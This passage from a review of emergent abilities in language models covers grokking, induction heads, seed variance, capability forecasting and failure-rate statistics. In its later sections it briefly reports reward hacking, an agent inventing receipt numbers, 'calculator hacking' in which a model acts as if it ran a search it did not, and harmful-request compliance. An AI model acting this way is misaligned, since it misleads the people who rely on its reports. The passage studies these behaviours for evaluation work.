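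Du and colleagues make a similar objection to the LaMDA result. If, as they suspect, Schaeffer and colleagues divided the Brier score by the number of options, only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing. The smaller models' apparently smooth improvement would then have happened entirely below the level of a useful answer. This objection depends on a guess about Schaeffer and colleagues' calculation, but Du and colleagues are right that a continuous metric needs a baseline for guessing just as much as an all-or-nothing one does.

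Du and colleagues give good evidence that some thresholds remain when the metric changes. Their evidence for sudden change is weaker, because scores rose gradually once the models had passed the threshold, which looks more like a bend in the curve than a jump. They used continuous metrics only on the exams. The mathematical problems required an exact answer, and the English set had 1,319 of them, so a model that could solve one in ten thousand would usually have scored zero. The figure of 2.2 applies only to models trained on the same text, split into tokens in the same way, so another developer cannot use it as a warning level.

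Differences in preparation may also explain part of the threshold. Developers differ in how much they train on the test task, which means using knowledge of what a test will require when training a model, without giving the model the test questions. A comparison of two models may therefore partly measure how well each was prepared. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, corrected for this by fine-tuning all the models on the same relevant data before testing them. Most of the apparent emergence vanished, including in cases that the choice of metric could not explain.

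Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that, after the correction, accuracy on MMLU began to rise at a much smaller model size. Perhaps the small models had already learned some of the relevant facts but could not yet use them in a multiple-choice exam. If so, the threshold that Du and colleagues found may partly mark the point where a model learns how to take the test. When a small model scores near chance on an unfamiliar kind of test, its developer should be slow to conclude that it lacks the underlying ability.

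Later reviews mostly conclude that the choice of metric explains some sudden gains but not all. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, find that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but that others persist, for example when repeated training runs split into successes and failures. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into how models work internally, reaches the same conclusion, citing sharp changes in continuous metrics and in the loss on individual examples. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), for instance, reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures. Researchers still cannot say in general which jumps in behaviour come from a change in a model's internal mechanisms.

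The original claims also continue to circulate. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) lists arithmetic as a sharp transition at 13 billion parameters, although Schaeffer and colleagues produced their best evidence of gradual improvement on arithmetic.

### A stricter meaning of emergence

Krakauer and colleagues argue that even a jump that appeared under every metric would not be enough to show emergence. They compare it to a computer program that works only when it is complete. The program's performance jumps when the programmer adds the last piece of code, but nobody would call its function emergent.

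Krakauer and colleagues distinguish two ways in which complex behaviour can arise. A quartz crystal produces an electric charge under pressure because of how large numbers of simple atoms interact, without anyone supplying the atoms with information about electricity. A language model, in contrast, takes in enormous amounts of structured information from human writing, and training adjusts each of its parameters to fit that information. An ability that surprises the model's developers may have come more or less directly from the training data, as the Bengali of Google's model did. Krakauer and colleagues do not rule out emergence in systems that learn, but they want evidence of what has happened inside the system as well as its outward performance.

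They list five conditions, at least some of which should hold:

- As the system grows, its parts take on a new organisation that allows a simpler description.
- A rapid change, like the freezing of a liquid, brings about such an organisation.
- The system forms compressed internal representations and uses them.
- It finds new basic elements with which to encode regularities.
- What it learns on one task helps it with different ones.

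One candidate is OthelloGPT, a small model that researchers trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. They reported that it had formed an internal representation of the board, which would be a compact model of the game that nobody had given it. But another study described the representation as a large collection of rules of thumb, and Krakauer and colleagues see only weak evidence that the model used it to predict legal moves. The question remains open even for a small model of one board game, and it will be much harder to settle for a commercial chatbot.

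*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) uses a thought experiment to show another problem with the usual definition. If developers had only ever built models large enough to have all these abilities, nobody would know that smaller models failed, and nobody would have called the abilities emergent, even though the large models would be exactly the same. "Emergent", as Wei and colleagues defined it, describes how a model compares with smaller ones and doesn't explain how the model works.

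The stricter standard is reasonable for a scientific claim about emergence. A jump that came with a new internal organisation would also be a good reason to look for changes on other tasks. But requiring the same standard before issuing a warning would do harm. Researchers can seldom explain how a large model performs a task, so a developer who waited for an explanation would nearly always wait too long.

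### Smoothness, prediction and practical effect

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one, even though answering one does not settle the others. The questions are whether the underlying change is smooth, whether anyone could have predicted it, and whether its practical effects arrive suddenly.

Improvement appears smoother on some tasks than on others. GPT-3's arithmetic seems to have improved fairly steadily, while phonetic transcription did not. MMLU scores stay flat and then rise, and the point at which they rise depends on how much practice the models have had with such tests.

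Predicting a gain is harder than finding a smooth curve afterwards. Schaeffer and colleagues chose their metrics after the large models' results were known. A developer making a forecast has to choose the metric in advance, extend the curve to a model that does not exist yet, and convert the result into the score that matters. In his 2023 reply, Wei said he had seen no substantial evidence that anyone could do that conversion. He and his colleagues had noticed that the loss on some tasks improved in small models whose scores were still close to random, but this had not enabled them to predict when the scores would rise. In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, the computer scientist Tianshi Li said the abilities were still unpredictable because Schaeffer and colleagues had not explained how to tell which metrics would show an abrupt improvement,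 or when.

The formula shows why the conversion is difficult. Suppose a developer forecasts that the next model will get each token right with a probability between 0.90 and 0.98. For most purposes that would be a good forecast, but it means a success rate anywhere from 35 to 82 percent on a ten-token answer. On a task of 100 steps, with the same range for each step, the success rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 13 percent.

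An abrupt change can also be predictable. Once Du and colleagues had found the threshold at a loss of 2.2, they could use an ordinary scaling law to estimate how large a model trained on the same data must be to pass it. They could make this estimate only after at least one model had passed the threshold.

The practical effect depends on what people use the model for. Wei gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23. The user wants 38, and 37 is no more useful than −2.591, even though it is closer. Barak (2023), in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, uses the analogy of an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete jumps gradually higher with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises from almost zero to near certainty over a short period. Many tasks that require reasoning are similar, because one wrong step can ruin everything after it. Barak adds that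 people often do not know how to break such a task into simpler steps until somebody has solved it, so they cannot use progress on the steps to forecast success on the task.

The AI Security Institute's simulated network attack, described earlier, is a good example of such a hurdle. A network's owner would care far more about the first complete takeover than about the moderate rise in the average number of steps completed.

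Partial success can matter too. An attacker who only partly succeeds may already have stolen something valuable, and a translation with one awkward phrase is still useful. A developer should choose an all-or-nothing metric when only complete success has consequences, and also use a continuous metric to track progress towards it.

### Testing a claimed jump

Suppose the bookkeeping company from the earlier example gives its agent batches of ten receipts to match. The old version completes 3 percent of the batches without an error and the new version 60 percent. Five checks would help the company find out where the jump came from:

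1. Change the metric. The company should rescore the saved answers by counting correct receipts. If errors are independent, the two scores correspond to about 70 and 95 percent of receipts right, which is a large improvement but a much less mysterious one. It should also work out what guessing would earn under each metric.
2. Enlarge the test set. With only 20 batches, the old version would have scored zero more often than not, and the company might have thought it could not do the task at all.
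3. Add intermediate models. The company can test sizes between the two versions or copies of the model saved during training. PaLM came in sizes of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, and gaps that large can make a gradual rise look like a cliff.
4. Repeat with new random seeds. A seed determines the random choices in training, such as the parameters' starting values. If only some of the repeated runs show the gain, the comparison of one old model with one new one was partly a matter of luck.
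5. Check for leaked test data. If the new version's training data included the test batches, it may have memorised the answers.

In the first four checks, the company must also give both versions the same prompts and the same amount of practice with the type of task. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends looking at different subsets of the questions, since one easy subset can produce most of a gain. It also recommends investigating the mechanism inside the model where possible.

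Searching the training data for the test's exact text cannot rule out a leak. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which measures how often AI agents take improper shortcuts, reviews research on how test data gets into training. An exact search can miss paraphrased questions and datasets built from the original test. Information can also leak without any copying if developers repeatedly check their models against the same hidden test and keep the changes that raise the score.

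*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a more thorough check. The researchers compared all 1,535 of their training tasks with 3,251 test problems from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking first for identical passages, then for near-duplicates, and then for tasks with the same meaning in different words. Only a developer with access to the training data can do this, but an outside tester can write new questions of the same difficulty and see whether the model scores as well on them.

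Rescoring requires only the saved answers, while repeating a large training run with a new seed could cost as much as the first run, so developers may have to study seeds in smaller models. When deciding whether to release the new version, the company should look for leaks first, because a leak would mean that the agent might fail on receipts it has never processed. If the 60 percent result repeats on new batches, the agent can do the work, whether the ability developed gradually or suddenly.

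## Sudden change inside the model, and attempts to predict it

Changing the metric does not remove every jump. In a few small networks, researchers have traced a jump to a change in how the network computes its answers. The best-understood such change built up over thousands of rounds of training before test scores changed. If developers could measure such a build-up in a large model, they would have an early warning. They can also try to forecast a large model's abilities from the results of smaller ones, without looking inside either.

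### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small networks on artificial datasets in which a fixed rule determines every answer. Some networks memorised their training examples but did no better than guessing on new ones, which would normally suggest that more training was pointless. After much more training, these networks went from guessing to perfect scores on new examples. Power and colleagues named this "grokking" and found that it took longer with smaller datasets.

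In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens inside such a network. They trained one to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 makes 7, using 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all the training pairs right, but its accuracy on the remaining pairs stayed low until about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data) and then rose to nearly 100 percent.

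The network had learned to treat numbers as rotations. It represents a and b as turns of a clock hand, which together bring the hand to a position that stands for a + b. If the sum passes 113, the hand goes round again, as the task requires. To choose an answer, the network computes cos(w(a + b − c)) for every candidate c, where w sets how far the hand turns for each unit. The cosine is 1, its maximum, when c is correct. With only one value of w, some wrong answers would score almost as high, but the network adds up the results for five values, and only the right answer scores well on all of them.

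Nanda and colleagues tested this account by deleting parts of the network's output. Deleting any one of the five frequencies (the values of w) greatly increased the loss, while deleting nearly everything else reduced the loss by 70 percent.

They then went back to copies of the network saved earlier in training and calculated two new measures. The excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after the five frequencies have gone from the output. Memorised answers hardly depend on those frequencies, so the excluded loss rises only as the network comes to rely on the general method. The restricted loss uses only the five frequencies and falls as the general method improves. Training had three phases:

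| Phase | Epochs | Loss on new pairs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Growth of the general method | 1,400 to 9,400 | High | Rises | Begins to fall |
| Removal of the memorised solution | 9,400 to 14,000 | Falls suddenly | Levels off | Continues to fall |

The excluded loss therefore began to rise about 8,000 epochs before the network did well on new pairs. The general method was already in place when the test scores jumped, and the jump came as training removed the memorised solution. The researchers attribute the removal to weight decay, a penalty on large parameters that developers often add to training. The general method needs smaller parameters than memorisation, so the penalty favours it. Grokking took much longer with a weaker penalty, and it did not happen without weight decay or a similar constraint.

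Grokking also depends on the amount of data. When Nanda and colleagues gave their networks enough examples, performance on training pairs and new pairs improved together. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking in networks that process images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on the kind of artificial data where Power and colleagues had found it. A long delay followed by a jump can therefore happen under certain training conditions, and there is little reason to assume that a commercial language model gains most of its abilities this way.

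### Induction heads

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) found an abrupt change in ordinary language models. Nearly all such models are transformers, which are built around attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. An induction head is an attention head that completes repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in the text and A occurs again, the head raises the probability of B.

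The researchers tracked 34 models during training and measured how much better each one predicted the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which shows how much the model gains from having more text to learn from. In models with more than one layer, the difference was under 0.15 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms) until the model had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens, and about 0.4 nats after 5 billion. Induction heads formed in the same period. The difference then stayed near 0.4 nats for the rest of training, and was similar in models of very different sizes. A difference of 0.4 nats means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th.

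The change made some predictions worse. On the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, the models became much better at completing "Dursleys", a name that had already appeared, but worse at predicting "Potter" in "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

Two events in the same period may have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also ran experiments that altered the models. An induction head normally depends on a head in an earlier layer, which records what came before each token, so single-layer models never formed one. When the researchers changed the design so that one layer was enough, single-layer models gained the ability too, and deeper models gained it sooner. Removing the induction heads from the smallest models removed almost all of their learning from context. The researchers did not do this with their largest models, for which they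 also had only about 15 saved copies to show the timing. So the evidence that induction heads cause most of this learning is strong for small models but only suggestive for large ones.

A developer who knew nothing about induction heads could have noticed this change, because it left a small bump in the average loss. But Olsson and colleagues point out that most abilities people care about, such as arithmetic, would make a microscopic difference to that average. Monitoring the loss curve would therefore reveal only very broad changes.

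*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* describes a change that did not show up in the loss. The researchers trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare one character at a time. Word length, vocabulary and the number of correct words all shifted at about the same point, as the output went from fragments to real words. This is weak evidence about commercial systems because it comes from one tiny model.

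Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They studied Pythia, a public family of language models with many saved copies from each training run. They compared five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten runs per size that differed only in the random seed. One task was to continue a sequence of numbers that had appeared earlier in the prompt. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, but all ten runs at each of the two largest sizes did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average, although the timing varied from run to run. The probability of the right answer stayed very low and then jumped between one saved copy and the next. Saved copies were typically 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000.

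To find the cause, Baherwani and colleagues compared the copies from just before and just after a jump. They identified the 16 attention heads that made the most difference, took their attention patterns from the later copy and imposed them on the earlier one. The earlier copy could then do much of what the later one could. They defined each ability by a single prompt, which makes jumps look sharper than an average over many prompts would, because a model learns different prompts at slightly different times. They report that the findings also held with several prompts.

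### Identical models with different results

To find out how much the random seed matters, Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained the same small models hundreds of times (*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, 2025). In one experiment, they trained 200 models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly failed.

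As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success once successful runs outnumbered failed ones. Suppose that one run in five succeeds at one size and four in five at the next. With these odds, a developer who trains one model of each size has a 64 percent chance of seeing the ability appear between them, a 32 percent chance of seeing no change, and a 4 percent chance of seeing it disappear.

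This complicates both sides of the argument over measurement. Zhao and colleagues accept that an individual model either learns the skill or fails to learn it, and the models still fell into these two groups when they replaced exact match with a continuous metric. But they dispute that the skill first becomes available at the size where a typical chart shows the jump. Models below a certain size never learned to add the longer numbers. A few runs succeeded just above that size, but most succeeded only at much larger sizes. A lucky random seed could therefore give a developer's model an ability at a smaller size than an accurate study of single runs had indicated.

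Hundreds of training runs of a large language model would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took a finished Qwen model with half a billion parameters, reset two of its final components to random values and trained it further. They did this 80 times. When a tenth of the new training data came from the general-knowledge exam MMLU, the runs split into two groups. One scored near zero because it failed to give valid multiple-choice answers, and the other scored at least 25 percent, the level expected from guessing. All the runs of a model three times as large scored about 25 percent or more. The training losses of the 80 runs, however, formed a single smooth cluster. The result shows that two groups can form in a real language model, but it is mostly about learning the format of the exam, and partly resetting a finished model is only a substitute for training it from the beginning.

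Seeds can also affect which rule a model follows. In another experiment, small models learned to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?". All the examples fitted both the correct rule, based on sentence structure, and a simpler one, based on word order, so a developer who tested only sentences like these could not have told which rule a model had learned. Zhao and colleagues then tested the models on sentences for which the two rules gave different answers. Most of the 80 larger models followed the correct rule every time, but some followed the simpler one every time.

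### Why internal measures give little warning

Nanda and colleagues found a signal that came thousands of epochs before the jump, but they could not have used it as a warning. To calculate the excluded loss, they had to know which five frequencies to remove, and they learned that from the finished network. Baherwani and colleagues likewise needed the copy from after the jump to find the attention patterns that were missing before it. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers usually derive such measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier copies.

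One measure in the grokking study, the sum of the squared parameters, did not require this knowledge, and anyone could have calculated it during training. It fell steadily while the general method was growing. But an observer could have learned from this fall only that something was changing, not what the network would soon be able to do. Nanda and colleagues say that they have no general way to predict when a jump will happen. They also needed a lot of manual work to understand a network with one layer and one task.

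A theory of why a sudden change happens can sometimes help researchers predict other effects. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes an explanation of grokking as a competition between two circuits (groups of connected parts that carry out a computation), one memorising and one general. Researchers used this explanation to predict two effects, which they then confirmed. One was "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned the general method goes back to memorising when its training continues on too little data. However, the theory concerns a known type of change on a known task.

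Internal measures are more useful when researchers have already found a mechanism in an earlier model. The test for induction heads uses random tokens repeated in the same order, so a developer can run it on any new transformer from the first day of training. If researchers identified the circuits behind a dangerous skill in one model, they could look for similar circuits in the next, provided it performs the skill in a similar way. This check would not work on the first model to develop the skill, because researchers would not yet know which circuits to look for.

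### Forecasting scores from the loss

Forecasts based on smaller models do not require anyone to understand the mechanism. They do require a test. In the most common method, the developer gives the test to several small models and records each one's score and loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, give a typical formula:

score = a × e^(c × loss) + b

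The developer fits the constants a, b and c to the small models' results, uses a scaling law to forecast the large model's loss, and puts that loss into the formula. This can work well if scores are already improving. If every small model is still guessing, the scores form a flat line, which gives no information about where a rise will begin. The loss thresholds that Du and colleagues found on two exams would cause this problem.

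OpenAI reported an early success with a forecast of this general kind. According to *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), the company claimed in its GPT-4 technical report to have predicted task performance from models trained with less than a ten-thousandth of the computation. OpenAI acknowledged that it still could not predict some abilities. It did not publish the details of its method, so outsiders cannot tell how many forecasts it tried or how it chose the ones it reported.

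Lourie, Hu and Cho checked how often the method's main assumption holds. They took results that other researchers had published for 46 tasks and looked for a smooth, predictable relationship between loss and score. They found that relationship for 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39 percent. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, varied too much, showed no trend, or stayed low before a sudden rise.

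Small differences in method could change the result. On a test of questions about a conversation, one collection of training text seemed better than another when the researchers measured loss on web pages, but worse when they measured it on computer code. On a test of common sense, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another that used a different number of answer options.

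The 39 percent figure applies to one collection of tasks and one set of models, so it is not an estimate for AI tests in general. Some of the failures may also be due more to the data than to the task. On one test, the models in one study showed no trend, while those in the other study, which covered a wider range of losses, showed a clearer one. Lourie and colleagues add that better methods may eventually make forecasts more reliable. Even so, these were well-known tests, and a developer who assumed a smooth relationship would have been wrong on most of them.

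Forecasting the loss can itself be difficult. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested them on models with up to 268 million. The quality of the fit depended mostly on how thoroughly they had tuned the training settings. When they tried four combinations of settings for each size, they found no scaling law. With 64 they found an imprecise one, and it became accurate only with 256. Small models are especially sensitive to these choices. At 4 million parameters, 8 percent of random settings came close to the best result, compared with 28 percent at 134 million. *Small-Scale Experiments* concludes that scaling laws exist in very small models, but that extending them to larger ones compounds small errors. Any error in the forecast loss then carries over into the forecast score.

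### Getting a signal from models that seem to fail

Several other methods try to extract information from small models that would score zero on an ordinary test. PassUntil, a repeated-sampling method from Hu and colleagues, has the model answer a question until it gets a fixed number of answers right, usually one or two. The estimated success rate is the number of right answers divided by the number of attempts. If the target is one right answer and the model first succeeds on its 20,000th attempt, the estimate is 0.005 percent. The researchers stop after about 100,000 attempts if none has succeeded.

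They then assume that the success rate follows the formula e^(−c × N^(−α)), where N is the number of parameters and c and α are constants to fit. As with the earlier formula for multi-token answers, halving c × N^(−α) turns the success rate into its square root. Suppose that each step up in model size halves this quantity and that the smallest model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts. The results would look like this:

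| Model | True success rate | Likely score on 100 questions, one attempt each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.3% | 0 |
| 3 | 5.6% | about 6 |
| 4 | 24% | about 24 |
| 5 | 49% | about 49 |

Someone could forecast the other three models from the true success rates of the first two, but not from their ordinary scores, which show no trend to extend.

Hu and colleagues trained models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, and used the smaller ones to forecast how well the largest would write code. The forecast was off by only 0.05 percent, but the largest model available for the forecast had 1.5 billion parameters, so the target model was just 1.6 times as large. On some other tasks, success rates rose faster than the forecasting formula allows, so forecasts for those tasks would have been too low.

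The method also needs a reliable way to check a very large number of answers, which is easy for code that can be tested and much harder for essays. The method doesn't work on multiple-choice tests, because a model guessing among four options is already right a quarter of the time, which hides any small improvement. Estimating how often a model will do something rare and harmful raises similar problems and some additional ones.

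Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, get their signal by fine-tuning weak models on the task. They noticed that scores then began to rise above guessing in weaker models than before, and that more fine-tuning data moved this point further. Their method turns the pattern into a forecast:

1. Take saved copies of a model from different points in its training, all of which still guess when they have only a prompt.
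2. Fine-tune each copy on different amounts of data for the task, and find the original loss at which scores begin to rise for each amount.
3. Fit a curve to these points. The researchers use E = k × (log D)^α + C, where E is the loss at which scores begin to rise, D is the amount of data, and the other letters are constants.
4. Extend the curve down to the few examples that a prompt contains. The result is a forecast of the loss at which a model will be able to do the task without fine-tuning.

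Snell and colleagues tried this on four benchmarks, including MMLU and a set of mathematical word problems, and their predictions were within 0.1 nats of the true point on all of them. In some cases they could accurately forecast an ability that needed up to four times as much computation to appear.

An error of 0.1 nats may be larger than it sounds, because loss falls slowly as computation increases. If doubling the computation lowered the loss by 0.05 nats, an error of 0.1 nats would correspond to a fourfold difference in computation, as large as the method's longest lead. The errors were often much smaller than this. But a fourfold lead is short compared with some of the steps developers have taken. GPT-3 had about 13 times as many parameters as the next largest model in its series, so even a perfect forecast with this lead could not have covered the gap.

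Larger models had also already shown the abilities that the four benchmarks test. The researchers needed this to check their forecasts, but it means they knew there was something to find. To forecast a new ability, a developer would need a test for it and hundreds of worked examples to train on. If the ability was dangerous, the developer would have to teach it to small models to estimate when large ones would acquire it without that training.

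Ruan and colleagues (2024) instead use correlations among many different families of models to improve predictions about a new one, as Snell and colleagues describe it. Lourie and colleagues explain that the method infers hidden variables that stand in for scale. This lets a developer draw on a much wider range of models than a single laboratory would train for the purpose. But the families differ in training data, preparation for tests and much else, and the reversals that Lourie and colleagues found show how much such differences can matter.

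*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes a related approach, in which researchers looked for simpler, small-scale tests whose results correlated with abilities that appeared later. They found these abilities harder to predict than others, though not completely unpredictable. Choosing the right proxy test still requires knowing what the later ability is.

### Known tasks and unnamed abilities

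Developers can best forecast average performance on a task they already test when small models have started to improve at it and the larger model will train on similar data. If the small models still appear to fail, sampling them repeatedly or fine-tuning them may allow a forecast for slightly larger models. Such forecasts describe a typical training run, but a developer usually pays for only one large run, and that run may have one of the less common outcomes.

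All these methods begin with a test, so none can forecast an ability that nobody has thought to test for. The loss cannot identify such an ability either. Du and colleagues found that models trained on the same text had the same abilities when they had the same loss. If this holds for planned models, a developer can predict that two with the same loss will be equally capable, but cannot list their abilities.

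The same applies to tendencies. Nanda and colleagues cite research in which increasing a model's parameters by as little as 30 percent led to reward hacking, where a model finds a way to earn its reward without doing what the developer wanted. A developer might not make a forecast before such a small increase. The bookkeeping company could use these methods to estimate how many batches of receipts its next model will match correctly. But somebody would have to think of giving the model tasks with missing receipts before the company could forecast whether it will invent receipt numbers.

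## Rare behaviour, small samples and misleading tests

Suppose the bookkeeping company has thought of the right test and gives its agent 200 tasks with missing receipts. If the agent invents no receipt numbers, the company still can't conclude that it never will. The behaviour may be too rare to appear in 200 tasks but common enough to cause trouble in a product used millions of times.

### The rule of three

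If an agent misbehaves at random in a share p of its tasks, it gets through one test cleanly with probability 1 − p. It gets through n independent tests cleanly with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, statisticians usually look for the p at which a clean result would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

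Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. The rule of three therefore states that if n independent tests produce no failures, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

For the company's 200 tasks, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1.5 percent. For 1,000 tests without a failure, it is 0.3 percent, which would mean up to 30,000 failures in ten million uses. The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero. But an agent that fails once in 10,000 tasks would pass all 1,000 tests about 90 percent of the time and still fail about 1,000 times in ten million uses. To lower the bound to one failure in ten million uses, the company would need 30 million tests without a failure.

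A test that finds no failures is much stronger evidence against common failures than against rare ones. Kaur (2026) makes this point in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, in response to critics who consider safety benchmarks nearly worthless. A model that complied with one harmful request in a hundred would have only a 0.5 percent chance of passing all 520 requests in AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, so a clean result nearly rules out that failure rate. A model that complied with one in a thousand would have a 59 percent chance of passing. For a rate of one in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000 requests to reduce the chance of a misleading clean result to 5 percent, and the largest of the eight benchmarks Kaur reviewed has 2,100.

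These figures assume independent tests, but testers often write many versions of the same few questions. If a model handles one version well, it will probably handle the others well. Kaur gives a standard correction that divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of versions per question and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 versions and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 tests are equivalent to about 294 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.3 to about 1 percent. Kaur describes the correction as approximate, but any positive correlation makes a clean result weaker evidence.

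Readers of a safety report often can't make even this calculation. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero and near-zero results published by AI developers. OpenAI's result came from repeated attempts at a single task, while Anthropic's was a count of different tasks with 30 attempts at each, so the two counts mean different things. When a developer reports 0 percent without a count, readers can't calculate a bound, and the zero may be rounded. The paper selected one result per developer, so it doesn't show how common such reporting is.

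### When real use differs from the tests

The rule of three applies only to uses that resemble the tests. Suppose the bookkeeping company's agent passes 1,000 tests, all with complete receipts. If 5 percent of customers' tasks lack a receipt and the agent invents a number in a fifth of those, the real failure rate is 1 percent. That would mean 100,000 invented numbers in ten million uses, over three times the maximum calculated with the rule. Passing more tests with complete receipts would lower the calculated maximum, but the real failure rate would still be 1 percent.

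Kaur compared the wording of two benchmarks with about 9,000 real user queries. The benchmark requests resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. This is limited evidence against the benchmarks, because they imitate people who are trying to cause harm, whereas the real queries came from ordinary users. A fairer comparison would use real attacks, but researchers have no large public collection of them.

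One solution is to build tests from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) evaluated OpenAI's method of having an unreleased model write the next reply in such conversations. They used about 1.3 million conversations and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. When the real rate of a misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the method predicted the direction correctly 84 percent of the time. For GPT-5.4, however, its forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming the previous model's rates would continue.

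The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and the real software around the model. They also acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. By the same arithmetic as before, the chance of it appearing is about 10 percent.

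The rule of three also covers only failures that testers can name. To estimate the chance of seeing a new kind of failure, statisticians use a method that I. J. Good published in 1953 for problems such as counting animal species. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. If 12 kinds of failure each occur exactly once in 1,000 test runs, the chance that the next run will show a new kind is about 1.2 percent.

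A developer that recalculates this figure after every test and stops when it looks low enough may be stopping because of a run of lucky results. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, derived an upper bound that remains valid however often the developer checks it. On records of real coding agents, this bound was tighter than the one from the older method corrected for repeated checks. It concerns how often new kinds of failure will occur, not how bad they will be, so an unseen failure with a probability of one in 10,000 could be a badly formatted file or a deleted database.

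### Forecasting from the most extreme queries

Most tests record one answer to each query, so they can't distinguish a model that would never give a harmful answer from one that would do so once in a thousand attempts. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get past their safeguards. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests when it had one attempt at each. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of the requests.

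Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these small probabilities to predict what will happen at a much larger scale. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a single answer to it will show the behaviour in question. They then use the riskiest queries in a small test to forecast how risky the worst query in a large deployment will be:

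1. Measure the elicitation probability p of every query in a test set of, say, 1,000.
2. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), which makes very small probabilities easier to compare.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot them against the logarithm of how rare such a query is. The highest score stands for a 1-in-1,000 query and the tenth highest for a 1-in-100 query.
4. Fit a straight line and extend it to rarer queries.

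The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. It implies that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p by the same factor. If that factor is two-thirds, a forecast might look like this:

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst one | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
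| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | Forecast |

In this example, a developer that took one answer to each of its 1,000 queries would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write up to 100,000 queries for each substance, made forecasts from small subsets and compared them with the results for larger subsets. The forecasts covered two versions of Anthropic's Claude and their base models. To save computation, the researchers usually measured the probability of one particular harmful answer.

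When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, the result was within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. Across all their forecasts of the worst query, including those from test sets of only 100 queries, 72 percent were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the true value 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

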